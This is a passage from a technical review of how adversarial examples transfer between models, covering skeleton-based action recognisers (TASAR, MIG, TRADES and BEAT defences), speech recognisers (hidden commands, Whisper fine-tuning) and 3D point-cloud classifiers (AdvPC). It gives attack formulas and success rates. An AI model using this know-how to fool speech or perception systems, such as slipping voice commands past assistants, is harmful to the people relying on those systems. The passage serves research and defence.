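This is almost the ordinary training gradient. At the default setting, the min-max step can hardly affect the result.

Stronger smoothing did not help either. With ST-GCN as the surrogate on NTU120, the average success rate on four victims was 19.3% at $\lambda = 0.001$ and between 16.3% and 17.7% at six larger values of up to 2. The rates at the larger values are consistent with a sample of only 168 motions, so gaps of two or three points could be chance. Still, if sharpness were the main obstacle, some of the larger values should have improved transfer.

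Diao and colleagues measured smoothness numerically for one recogniser, ST-GCN on HDM05, with no image classifier for comparison. This test moves the motion and leaves the weights alone. It records how much the loss changes after a step of length $a$ in a random direction:

| Step $a$ | Ordinary ST-GCN | ST-GCN with TASAR's layers |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 7.46 | 2.66 |
| −0.6 | 4.34 | 1.03 |
| −0.4 | 2.08 | 1.77 |
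| 0.4 | 2.06 | 2.27 |
| 0.6 | 4.33 | 1.40 |
| 1.0 | 7.24 | 2.31 |

A perturbation that changes all 4,500 values of a motion by the full budget of 0.01 has a length of about 0.67, so these step sizes are relevant. TASAR's surrogate is much smoother for the larger steps but slightly less smooth at a step of 0.4, although Diao and colleagues describe it as smoother at every size.

A smaller change in the loss does not necessarily mean a better attack. If the added layers halved every logit, for example, the loss would change about half as much for motions that the recogniser confidently gets wrong. But with two classes, every gradient would keep its sign, so I-FGSM would produce the same adversarial example.

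### The motion gradient

TASAR also changes the gradient to account for movement over time, using a method that Lu and colleagues introduced for their label-free attack. An ordinary attack computes a separate gradient for each frame. But a joint's position in one frame largely determines its position in the next, which Lu and colleagues model as

$$x_t = A_t\, x_{t-1} + B_t + \text{noise}$$

They fit $A_t$ and $B_t$ to the original motion. If a change in frame $t-1$ carried over into frame $t$, its full effect on the loss would be

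$$\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\right)_{d1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}} + A_t\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}$$

Suppose the gradient for one coordinate of the wrist is 0.2 at frame $t-1$ and −0.5 at frame $t$, and $A_t$ is 0.9. The first-order motion gradient at frame $t-1$ is 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.25. The ordinary attack would raise the coordinate at frame $t-1$, but an attack using the motion gradient would lower it, matching the sign of the gradient at frame $t$.

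A second-order version uses the two previous frames to predict the next, and so takes acceleration into account:

$$x_t = C_t\, x_{t-1} + D_t\, x_{t-2} + E_t + \text{noise}$$

TASAR gives the ordinary gradient a weight of 0.8 and the first-order and second-order motion gradients 0.1 each. In the wrist example, the ordinary and first-order parts add up to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−0.25) = 0.135. The second-order gradient would have to be below −1.35 to reverse the step, so in TASAR the coordinate would probably still rise.

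The attack sets the change in each frame separately, so a change in one frame does not carry over to the others. In practice, the motion gradient blends each frame's gradient with those of the next two frames, much as TIM blends the gradients of neighbouring pixels.

In Lu and colleagues' own experiments, the second-order gradient made motions look more natural but improved transfer only slightly. With I-FGSM in the label-free attack on NTU60, it lowered their measure of visible distortion from 95.9 to 65.6 and raised the average fooling rate on six victim models by 1.8 points. When used in SMART, it raised the transfer rate by less than one point for every pair of recognisers.

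### TASAR's results

Averaged over four surrogates, TASAR's untargeted success rate is 39.8% on NTU60 and 31.3% on NTU120. These rates are 10.7 and 5.6 points higher than those of MIG, the best image method in the same test.

The improvement depends heavily on the victim. These are success rates on NTU60, in percent, averaged over the surrogates other than the victim itself:

| Victim | I-FGSM | MIG | TASAR |
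|---|---|---|---|
| MS-G3D | 11.1 | 35.6 | 58.0 |
| 2s-AGCN | 16.6 | 30.5 | 50.1 |
| FR-HEAD | 25.6 | 37.4 | 46.5 |
| ST-GCN | 25.3 | 27.7 | 36.4 |
| CTR-GCN | 16.4 | 20.3 | 26.1 |
| SkateFormer | 16.6 | 19.8 | 20.1 |

TASAR beats MIG by about 20 points on MS-G3D and 2s-AGCN, but barely at all on SkateFormer, the only transformer among the victims.

TASAR's transferability also depends on the surrogate. On NTU120, it averages 39.7% with MS-G3D as the surrogate but only 20.5% with ST-GCN, slightly below plain MI-FGSM's 21.1%. Diao and colleagues' NTU120 plots show that TASAR smooths ST-GCN's loss surface too, so attacks on a smoothed surrogate do not always transfer better than a simple image attack. These results also conflict with Diao and colleagues' conclusion that TASAR transfers consistently across all surrogates and victims.

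TASAR's targeted attacks rarely produce the chosen label. Their average success rate on the victim models is between 6.8% and 9.3%, depending on the surrogate, compared with at most 3.4% for MI-FGSM. Diao and colleagues' 2024 preprint, which calls its version of the attack PDBA (post-train dual Bayesian attack), reports the same averages for PDBA but better results for MI-FGSM. TASAR's advantage therefore depends partly on which MI-FGSM runs are more reliable.

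### How much each part adds

Diao and colleagues varied the number of added networks and noisy copies with ST-GCN as the surrogate on NTU60. The averages below cover 2s-AGCN, MS-G3D, CTR-GCN and FR-HEAD:

| Attack | Mean of the four victims |
|---|---|
| I-FGSM on the ordinary surrogate | 12.7% |
| One added network, no noisy copies | 40.2% |
| Three added networks, no noisy copies | 39.6% |
| Three added networks with 20 noisy copies each | 42.6% |
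| The same with the motion gradient | 49.6% (2024), 44.2% (2025) |

The fourth row comes from the preprint. The 2025 paper also lists 44.2% for that setting, supposedly without the motion gradient, but that is the same as the result for the complete attack.

Most of the improvement comes from adding a single network, which gains 27.5 points without noisy copies, averaging over several networks or a motion gradient. Using three networks instead of one does not help, and the noisy copies add about three points.

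Diao and colleagues' plots show a smoother surface with the added networks even before the noise is added, so smoothing may still play a part. But a single added network is hardly a sample from a distribution of models, and it can change only how the attack weights the classes. Changing the loss function on the ordinary recogniser might therefore have much the same effect. They did not test this control, which would take little compute.

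The preprint tests the motion gradient on three datasets with two surrogates each. The gradient raises average success in five of the six cases, by 7.2 points for ST-GCN on NTU60 and by 1.8 to 3.6 points in the other four. For ST-GCN on NTU120, it lowers average success from 20.5% to 18.0%. Diao and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement as consistent.

The advantage over other Bayesian surrogates is mainly one of cost. With MS-G3D as the surrogate, the preprint gives these averages over the four other recognisers:

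| Attack | HDM05 | NTU60 | NTU120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian attack by Li and colleagues | 36.3% | 36.2% | 37.5% |
| PDBA | 37.9% | 41.4% | 35.7% |

The 2025 paper adds a comparison with ST-GCN as the surrogate on NTU60. The average success rate over five victims is 38.8% for TASAR, 38.6% for three complete networks sampled from the posterior, and 40.6% for sampling both the complete networks and the added layers. Sampling complete networks smooths the whole recogniser, so its success is better evidence for the sharp-loss explanation than TASAR's. But it also averages several networks, and ensembles can improve transfer for other reasons.

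### TRADES and BEAT

Diao and colleagues tested TASAR against two defences. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean inputs against stable predictions under attack. BEAT, the Bayesian defence from *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers* (2022), models clean motions, adversarial motions and the classifier together. He Wang and Yunfeng Diao worked on both BEAT and TASAR, and TASAR's attack uses BEAT's idea of adding Bayesian layers.

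These are TASAR's success rates on NTU60, in percent:

| Surrogate | Victim | No defence | TRADES | BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | MS-G3D | 64.6 | 10.2 | 52.3 |
| ST-GCN | CTR-GCN | 20.3 | 12.5 | 19.5 |
| MS-G3D | ST-GCN | 48.9 | 19.8 | 40.6 |
| MS-G3D | CTR-GCN | 41.5 | 17.7 | 32.3 |

TRADES stops most of the attacks that work without a defence, while BEAT lowers success by at most 12 points. Some of the remaining successes against TRADES may be errors the model also makes on clean inputs. MI-FGSM, with MS-G3D as the surrogate, succeeds 23.4% of the time against an ST-GCN trained with TRADES and 22.4% against an undefended one, so TRADES appears useless in that case unless such errors make up much of the count.

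MI-FGSM also beats TASAR against the TRADES version of ST-GCN, by 3.6 points with either surrogate, although Diao and colleagues report that TASAR transfers best against the defences. On HDM05, TASAR's success rate against TRADES is 10% to 12% with MS-G3D as the surrogate and 3% to 4% with ST-GCN.

### Other explanations

*Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022) points out that a skeleton usually has fewer than 100 degrees of freedom, so small changes have fewer values over which to add up than in an ImageNet picture. This cannot fully explain the weak transfer, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, fewer than a motion's 4,500, and plain averaging over three convolutional surrogates still fooled other convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 about half the time. No experiment has varied the number of joints or frames while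 holding everything else fixed.

When Diao and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.05, with MS-G3D as the surrogate on NTU60, transfer improved steadily. A budget of 0.01 therefore limits these attacks. But larger budgets should help on images too, so the test does not explain why momentum and DIM improve transfer less on skeletons than on images.

The 2024 preprint suggests that recognisers learn different features because they define the skeleton's graph differently, but the results show no simple pattern of this kind. With TASAR, examples built on STTFormer, a transformer, fool the graph network 2s-AGCN 54.3% of the time, while examples built on the graph network ST-GCN fool CTR-GCN, another graph network, only 20.3% of the time. A direct test would be to train two copies of a recogniser that differ only in their graph.

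Lu and colleagues found that their label-free attack worked less well on 2s-AGCN, which combines joints and bones, than on its joint network alone. With the second-order motion gradient and momentum, the attack's fooling rate on NTU60 was 36.6% for the joint network and 19.3% for 2s-AGCN. The gap was smaller on NTU120, at 29.1% and 25.0%. The joint network may have been unusually easy to fool because the attack's encoder was based on the same kind of network. In Diao and colleagues' results, TASAR most often fools the two recognisers that use both joints and bones, so adding a bone stream does not reliably protect a recogniser.

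*Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* argues that existing attacks cannot be applied directly to skeletal motion, because a believable motion must roughly preserve bone lengths and keep changes in joint angles and speed small. These physical constraints may explain the low rates of SMART and CIASA, but not the weak results of MI-FGSM and DIM, since both ignore the constraints in Diao and colleagues' benchmark.

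**Unsuitable transformations.** DIM was designed for pixel grids. Lu and colleagues trained their encoder on motions altered in ways that suit skeletons, such as changing the pose, jittering the joints, or cropping and stretching the sequence in time. An attacker could average gradients over copies of a motion altered in these ways, as the strongest input-transformation attacks do with images. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Diao and colleagues tried this, so DIM's weak result is little evidence about input transformations in general.

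The role of sharpness also needs a more controlled test. An attacker could train an otherwise unchanged recogniser with SAM and run plain I-FGSM on it, as Gubri and colleagues did with images. This would flatten the loss of the whole surrogate without adding layers, averaging several networks or changing the attack.

### A retest and newer attacks

Chang and colleagues, none of whom worked on TASAR, retested it in 2026 on 100STYLE, a motion-capture dataset with little noise. They protected the victim models with randomised smoothing, attacked each of four recognisers with examples built on the other three, and gave every attack 2,000 iterations. TASAR averaged 45.7%, compared with 44.7% for MI-FGSM and 64.9% for MIG.

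MIG's lead came with much larger distortions. Bone lengths varied 11 times as much in its motions as in TASAR's, and it did more than six times worse on a measure of jerky movement. Chang and colleagues report no common limit on the size of the perturbation, so the attacks cannot be ranked on success rate alone. TASAR distorted the motions less than MI-FGSM at about the same success rate. The retest also changed the dataset, defence and number of iterations, so it does not directly contradict the NTU60 results.

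Chang and colleagues' own attack succeeded 97.5% of the time without any surrogate. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to generate realistic motions by removing noise, and pushes the original motion towards what the model has learned about a randomly chosen other class. This could change the action itself, so some of the victims' new labels might be correct. In a user study, participants looked for altered motions among originals with the same label, and the motions altered by this attack were the hardest to spot. This result makes an obvious change of action less likely, but the participants did not have to name the action they saw.

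Other recent work has moved away from transfer. *Bones of Contention* (2025) presents two attacks that query the victim model but aim to use far fewer queries than earlier attacks, and it proposes four defences. *QCLR* (2026) also proposes a defence, for recognisers that learn without labels. It adds a quantisation module, which restricts values to a limited set.

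## Speech recognition

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, built more than 250,000 adversarial recordings, each meant to make a speech recogniser output a chosen command, and none worked on a second recogniser. This result covers only targeted attacks on one family of models. Untargeted attacks do transfer between speech recognisers, and in 2022 researchers got targeted attacks to transfer between models first trained on large amounts of untranscribed speech.

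### What a recogniser outputs

An image classifier picks one label for the whole picture. A typical speech recogniser cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and gives each frame a probability for every character and for a blank. A decoder then searches for a likely text. It merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, so "ll-occ-k" becomes "lock". The usual loss for such models, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), is the negative logarithm of

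$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to y}\; \prod_{t} p_t(\pi_t \mid x)$$

where the sum runs over every frame-by-frame string $\pi$ that reduces to the text $y$. With three frames, for example, five strings reduce to "no": "nno", "noo", "-no", "n-o" and "no-".

The standard targeted attack, by Carlini and Wagner, looks for a quiet perturbation $\delta$ that makes the attacker's text $y^*$ likely:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log p(y^* \mid x + \delta) + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

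Every word of the target has to come out right. An untargeted attack only has to spoil the transcript, and researchers measure the damage by the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words spoken. If someone says five words and the recogniser outputs eight unrelated ones, the rate is (5 + 0 + 3)/5, or 160%.

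Most of the studies below measure the perturbation's loudness as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 30 decibels, the perturbation has a thousandth of the recording's power, and at 5 decibels, it has about a third.

### No transfer in 2020

Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser with a recurrent network, on the audiobook recordings of LibriSpeech. The copies differed only in their random seed, and each had a word error rate of about 8%. The group ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 98 recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly, with 11 target texts such as "open the door". This gave 17,243 adversarial examples, some quiet and some with more audible distortion. None made another copy output the target text, and the text did not appear among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts.

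Copies trained with the same seed resisted just as well. All the copies also resisted a second attack just as well. This attack, projected gradient descent, pushes an example well past the point where the surrogate first outputs the target. Abdullah and colleagues report 239,968 examples from it.

These examples are far from independent, because the group saved many from each run. The first test had only 98 × 11 = 1,078 combinations of recording and text. Still, no successes in about a thousand independent trials would put the true success rate below roughly 0.3%.

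Transfer did occur when the target was close to the original. For each recording, the group chose the surrogate's second most likely transcript as the target, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". Low-confidence examples transferred 6.5% of the time and high-confidence ones 40%. With the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3.0% and 31%. Some of these successes may not be targeted transfer in the usual sense, since any disturbance that makes the correct transcript less likely could leave a close runner-up as the most likely one.

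### The dispute over ten commands

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, dispute the conclusion that such attacks almost never transfer. They also attacked DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's method, but added a noise model to make the examples more robust, much as input transformations do for images. They hid each of ten commands in a two-second clip of music and saved 150 candidates per command. Five commands transferred:

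| Command | Examples that fooled the surrogate, DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Microsoft's programming interface | Microsoft's website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 99% | 85% | 64% |
| "how is the weather" | 78 | 17% | 96% | 91% |
| "open the front door" | 59 | 17% | 22% | 19% |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0% | 43% | 4% |
| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0% | 95% | 75% |

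The other five commands failed on the surrogate, before transfer. Chen and colleagues found only fragments of them, such as "to my home" for "navigate to my home". Every command that worked on the surrogate therefore transferred to Microsoft's recogniser at least sometimes. But the 141 examples in the first row all come from one attack on one piece of music, so the table amounts to five trials.

Chen and colleagues also used a looser success criterion than the 2020 study. They counted an attack as successful if the command appeared anywhere among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or the five that Microsoft's API returned. This cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Abdullah and colleagues had also checked the top ten transcripts and had not found the command.

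Loudness probably matters more. The signal-to-noise ratios ranged from 3.9 to 12.2 decibels, so the perturbation had between 6% and 41% of the music's power. Chen and colleagues argue that the earlier examples overfitted to DeepSpeech and carried only weak features of the target phrase. They add that an attack can squeeze "weather" into about 120 milliseconds, faster than anyone could say it, and that another recogniser may not recognise the word at that speed. The shorter clips produced examples in which the word's timing was closer to normal speech, and two-second clips gave the best results.

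Their results suggest that the successful examples contain something close to the spoken command. "Turn off the light" fooled Microsoft's interface 95% of the time but never fooled the next version of DeepSpeech. If the attack had exploited quirks of DeepSpeech, the next version should have been easier to fool than Microsoft's interface. The two studies are therefore compatible, since quiet perturbations fitted to one DeepSpeech model do not make another transcribe the target sentence, while louder and more robust ones sometimes do.

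### How specific the target is

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, attribute the failures to the number of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 170,000 English words, five words can form

$$170{,}000^5 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{26}$$

different sequences. A targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier has to force one label out of a thousand, and even that transfers much less easily than an untargeted attack. Olivier and colleagues call the attack on speech "very targeted" and tested the idea from both sides.

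They first made an image attack more specific by forcing a ResNet's $k$ most probable labels into a chosen order on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. With $k = 3$, for example, the model might have to rank "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third for a picture of an airplane. The attack minimised the difference between the surrogate's output and a target distribution over the classes. The white-box success rate stayed above 95% for every $k$, but the transfer success rate fell from above 30% at $k = 1$ towards 10% as $k$ grew.

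Olivier and colleagues describe 10% as the score of a random model, which is right if they scored each position separately. If all the positions had to match, chance at $k = 3$ would be 1 in 720, and a 10% rate would be substantial transfer.

They then tried a less specific speech attack, which only had to put the word "But" in front of the correct transcript. They trained five small Conformers, recognisers that combine convolution with attention, made 100 examples on each, and tested them on the other four. The word appeared 18% of the time on average. Olivier and colleagues compare this with the 0% for whole sentences in 2020, but the 2020 tests were on DeepSpeech. The proper control would have been to force whole sentences on the same Conformers.

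Their explanation builds on the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. A more demanding target depends on more of these features, so the surrogate and the victim must share more of them.

### Which parts of the recogniser matter

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for causes inside the recogniser. Changing DeepSpeech's components told them nothing, because targeted transfer stayed at 0% whatever they did. They therefore built a recogniser with about 250,000 weights that only had to tell the spoken digits one to nine apart. They trained five copies with the same settings and seed, made 4,050 examples, and counted how often another copy gave the chosen digit. Then they changed one thing at a time and trained again:

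| Version | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| Original digit recogniser | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits in place of audio | 19% |
| Learned layers in place of the fixed MFCC features | 60% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label per recording in place of a character sequence | 99% |
| 30 possible words in place of 9 | 19% |
| Sequences of four digits | 4% |

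MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients) are hand-designed features that imitate human hearing. The second row suggests that sound itself is not what hinders transfer, since attacks transferred less when the same pipeline was used on images. The attack had no hard limit on the size of the perturbation, so the rates are useful only for comparing with one another.

Longer sequences may transfer less often because more words have to transfer. If each digit transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would do so $0.42^4$, or 3.1%, of the time, close to the measured 4%. The same calculation does not explain the zeros for DeepSpeech. Of the 1,755 examples targeting "take a picture", about 12 should have transferred even if each of the three words did so at only the 19% rate of the 30-word recogniser. Each word must have transferred far less often on DeepSpeech, which is consistent with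 its larger vocabulary and network.

The digit test also weakens a 2020 explanation for poor transfer. Abdullah and colleagues had attributed it to small random differences in how graphics cards carry out training, which make even copies trained with the same seed differ. The five copies of the single-label recogniser were also trained separately, yet 99% of the examples transferred between them.

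Abdullah and colleagues concluded that real recognisers would probably remain robust to these attacks, because speech recognition involves long sequences and large vocabularies.

### Self-supervised pretraining

That forecast failed for a newer kind of recogniser, which uses self-supervised pretraining. The network first learns from unlabelled recordings, for instance by predicting hidden stretches of sound from their surroundings. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller amount of transcribed speech. Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Data2Vec work this way.

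Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, found the first signs that targeted attacks transfer between recognisers with self-supervised pretraining. They measured the word error rate against the attacker's text, so a lower rate means a more successful attack. The rate never fell below 85.8% between recognisers without this pretraining. It was 62.7% when attacks made on a large Wav2Vec2 were tested on a base Wav2Vec2 with different starting weights, but 91.4% in the other direction.

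Olivier, Abdullah and Raj followed with a much stronger attack. They took 85 LibriSpeech recordings of three to seven seconds and gave each the transcript of an unrelated recording of similar length as its target. They added the losses of two surrogates, Wav2Vec2-Large and HuBERT-Large, and ran the attack for 10,000 steps at about 30 decibels. A third model, Data2Vec-Base, decided which step's perturbation to keep. These are the results on 12 other recognisers:

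| Victims | Targeted score | Untargeted score |
|---|---|---|
| Six recognisers pretrained on the same kind of audiobook data as the surrogates | 50.4–80.9% | 100% |
| WavLM-Base, pretrained on audiobooks and other speech | 21.7% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2-Large, pretrained on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings | 19.7% | 100% |
| Four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining | 5.9–7.5% | 63.3–90.6% |

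The targeted score is one minus the word error rate against the attacker's text. A score of 80% means that about four words in five matched that text, but it doesn't directly measure how many sentences were perfect. The 2020 study counted only perfect sentences, so comparing its 0% with 80% exaggerates the change. The last row gives a fairer baseline, since the same examples scored at most 7.5% there.

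The untargeted score is the word error rate against what the speaker said, capped at 100%. Olivier and colleagues write that the four recognisers in the last row partly resisted the attack. But for three of them, the error rate rose from at most 3.5% on clean recordings to between 63% and 91% under attack, even though the adversarial examples were optimised for a different purpose. An attacker who only wants to ruin the transcript therefore does not need the victim model to be pretrained.

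To isolate the effect of pretraining, Olivier and colleagues compared versions of Wav2Vec2 with the same architecture, using a weaker attack with one surrogate and 1,000 steps. They scored agreement character by character, a measure on which two random sentences already score 15% to 20%. Examples from pretrained surrogates fine-tuned on 960 hours of speech scored 25% to 47% on separately pretrained models and 7% to 11% on models without pretraining. Examples transferred between two models without pretraining scored 19% and 23%, hardly above chance.

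Wav2Vec2 has neither MFCCs nor a recurrent network, so removing those two obstacles was not enough for attacks to transfer. The victim's accuracy does not explain the results either. A pretrained model with only ten hours of fine-tuning had a word error rate of 11.1%, close to the 11.3% of the base model without pretraining, yet attacks from the large pretrained surrogates scored about 43% on it. When the ten-hour model was the surrogate, its attacks scored only 13% and 6% on the large models, so a good surrogate also needs to be accurate.

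Olivier and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes models learn more of the same features. A network can transcribe speech using only some of the information in the sound, and two networks may use different parts of it, whereas predicting the sound itself requires nearly all of it. They did not measure how many features the models share. The drop from at least 50% to about 20% when the pretraining data differ suggests that the data matter as well as the method.

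### Fine-tuned copies of public recognisers

Abdullah and colleagues noted one possible exception in 2020. An earlier attack, CommanderSong, had transferred commands from the open-source recogniser Kaldi to the commercial service iFlytek, and they suspected that iFlytek used a fine-tuned version of Kaldi. Many organisations now build their recognisers by fine-tuning a public model. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well untargeted attacks transfer from the public model to a fine-tuned copy.

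They fine-tuned four public models (two versions of Whisper, a Wav2Vec2 and MMS) on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attack, at 27 decibels, used only the public version of each model and raised the fine-tuned copies' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. On the public models, the same examples produced an average error rate of 136%. Increasing the Polish fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the error rate under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%.

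Rates above 100% come partly from how Whisper generates text. It predicts each piece from the pieces before it, so a disturbed recording can lead it to repeat itself or produce fluent text that was never spoken. Readers cannot tell from such a transcript that something went wrong. In one case, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching.

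Nafez and colleagues then trained copies to resist these attacks, mixing in examples built on the public model and examples built on the public model and the copy together. Their defence lowered the average error rate under attack to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary adversarial training, and raised it on clean speech from 16.4% to 18.9%. The protection weakens as the attacker's surrogate comes closer to the victim. These are word error rates for defended copies:

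| What the attacker uses | Whisper-Medium, Polish | Wav2Vec2, Polish | Whisper-Medium, Portuguese | Wav2Vec2, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| A copy with the same defence, trained on other data | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| A copy that differs only in its seed | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| The victim itself | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

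The third row is an untargeted counterpart to the 2020 test of near-identical recognisers. Attacks made on a surrogate that differs only in its seed add 75% to 80% as many errors, beyond those on clean speech, as a direct attack does. In the 2020 test, which used targeted attacks, nothing transferred. The goal of the attack probably explains much of this difference, although the models also differ, since both copies in the third row start from the same public weights. Nafez and colleagues did not test targeted attacks.

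### Momentum, transformations and ensembles on audio

Nafez and colleagues also tested several image methods on speech, but only against their defended copies. The averages below cover three models in Polish and Portuguese, with adversarial examples built on the public models. The defended copies average 15.8% without an attack.

| Attack | Steps | Mean word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, without momentum | 1,000 | 24.1% |
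| A-PGD, with momentum and an adaptive step size | 50 | 24.0% |
| M-DI², with momentum and random transformations | 50 | 25.1% |
| A-PGD with random transformations | 50 | 26.0% |

A-PGD matches the plain attack with a twentieth of the steps, but the two differ in step size as well as momentum, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of momentum.

At each step, the attack applies one mild change to the recording, such as shifting it in time, stretching it, altering its pitch or volume, or filtering some frequencies. These changes suit audio better than DIM's resizing suits skeleton data. They raised the error rate under A-PGD in all six cases, by 2.0 points on average. A-PGD alone adds about eight points to the clean error rate, so the transformations increase its effect by about a quarter.

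The group adapted CWA, an ensemble attack that looks for weaknesses several surrogates share. Against the defended Polish copies, it produced an error rate 1.9 to 2.3 points higher than A-PGD did with a single surrogate, but took about twelve times as much computation. The six surrogates were checkpoints from one training run, so they probably had similar weaknesses, which would limit the benefit of using an ensemble.

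All these victims had trained on momentum attacks much like the ones in the test, which probably shrinks the differences between methods. The evidence on undefended recognisers is indirect. Chen and colleagues built examples on Kaldi using code from Devil's Whisper, an earlier attack with momentum. Two commands worked on both Google's and Microsoft's services, but they ran no version without momentum. Olivier and colleagues combined two surrogates and kept dropout on during the attack, which varies the surrogate at each step much as Ghost Networks does. They plotted the loss for one recording with and without dropout. Without it, the attack fitted the surrogate faster but did much worse on the other recognisers, the same overfitting as on images. With dropout on, the victim without pretraining still resisted the target text.

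## Three-dimensional point clouds

A point cloud represents an object as a set of points on its surface, each with three coordinates. Laser scanners produce such data, and self-driving cars and robots use it to recognise what is around them. Attacks that aim only to fool the surrogate often succeed less than 5% of the time against other point-cloud classifiers. The best attacks of 2025 and 2026 succeed about half the time, but they move the points much further.

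### The data and the classifiers

Most tests use ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories. Researchers sample 1,024 points from each object, which gives 3,072 values, the same number as in a CIFAR-10 image. ScanObjectNN contains about 15,000 objects from real scans, which have noise, missing parts and background clutter.

The points have no order, so listing them differently describes the same object. PointNet, an early network that works directly on points, applies the same small network $h$ to every point $p$ and keeps only the largest value of each feature:

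$$F(P) = g\left(\max_{p \in P} h(p)\right)$$

PointNet takes the maximum of each feature over all the points, so its output doesn't depend on their order. PointNet++ also groups nearby points at one scale or several, which lets it recognise local shapes. DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and recomputes those neighbours at every layer. Newer classifiers include PCT, a transformer, and PointMamba, which processes the points as a sequence.

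An attacker can move, add or delete points. Adding or deleting breaks the match between original and altered points, so the usual perturbation budget no longer applies. Most transfer tests therefore move points, by at most 0.18 or 0.45 along each axis. If the objects fit in a ball of radius 1, as is common, these budgets are 9% and 22.5% of the ball's diameter, compared with about 6% of the pixel range for the usual image budget of 16/255.

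### Which image methods carry over

Signed-gradient attacks need only a gradient for each coordinate, so they work unchanged on point clouds. According to *PWAVEP* (2026), early attacks adapted from images, including FGSM, had high success rates but often left conspicuous points floating off the surface. Momentum also needs no change. Most of the attacks below use the Adam optimiser, which keeps a running average of gradients, but none of the studies tests momentum separately or attacks an ensemble of surrogates.

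The natural counterparts of image transformations for point clouds are rotating, shifting, shearing or jittering the object itself. The image methods do not carry over directly. DIM resizes the image, which requires a pixel grid that point clouds lack. TIM smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels, but neighbours in a list of points may lie on opposite sides of the object. Shuffling blocks of the list, as BSR does with blocks of an image, would not change PointNet's output, which does not depend on the order of the points.

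### AdvPC

The first attack designed to transfer between point-cloud networks uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an object into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. An autoencoder trained on ordinary objects tends to rebuild an ordinary-looking object even from a perturbed one. Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019), in *AdvPC*, therefore looked for perturbations that survive this reconstruction:

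$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; (1-\gamma)\, \ell\left(f(P + \Delta)\right) + \gamma\, \ell\left(f(G(P + \Delta))\right)$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate, $G$ is the autoencoder, and $\ell$ is a loss that falls as a wrong label's score overtakes the others. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives an ordinary attack. A positive $\gamma$ improved transfer but lowered success on the surrogate, so Hamdi and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.25$.

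The tests covered PointNet, two versions of PointNet++ and DGCNN, with ten perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.75. The average transfer rate was 24.9% for AdvPC, 11.5% for the earlier 3D-Adv attack and 8.9% for the KNN attack, which tries to keep the altered surface smooth. These rates include objects that the victim model misclassified before the attack, which made up about 7.6% on average. If those objects stayed misclassified after the attack, AdvPC turned about 19% of correct answers into errors, 3D-Adv about 4% and KNN about 1%.

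A perturbation that survives one autoencoder may not survive another. With a budget of 0.18, placing a newly trained autoencoder in front of DGCNN cut AdvPC's white-box success rate from 94.8% to 17.2%. AdvPC still outperformed 3D-Adv, which reached 9.2%, but much of AdvPC's perturbation apparently depended on the particular autoencoder used to craft it.

### The Imperceptible Transfer Attack

*Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Liu and Hu, 2021) makes two changes to the basic attack. First, it moves each point only along its normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface, by less than 0.02. This leaves one value per point to optimise instead of three. The points leave the original surface, but if neighbouring points move by similar amounts, the surface only swells or shrinks slightly.

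The second change is a transformation $T$, a small network that learns to disrupt the attack. The attacker first looks for an altered object $P'$ that fools the surrogate both with and without the transformation. They then train $T$ to minimise

$$L\left(f(T(P')), y\right) + L\left(f(T(P)), y\right) + 10\, D_C\left(P', T(P')\right)$$

The first term rewards $T$ for restoring the correct label. The second keeps the transformed original recognisable, which is only assumed for most image transformations. The third limits the distortion. After ten rounds, the attacker uses the surrogate and the trained transformation together to build the final example.

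Liu and Hu tested five classifiers, using objects that the classifiers had recognised before the attack. These are average success rates over all 20 pairs of surrogate and victim:

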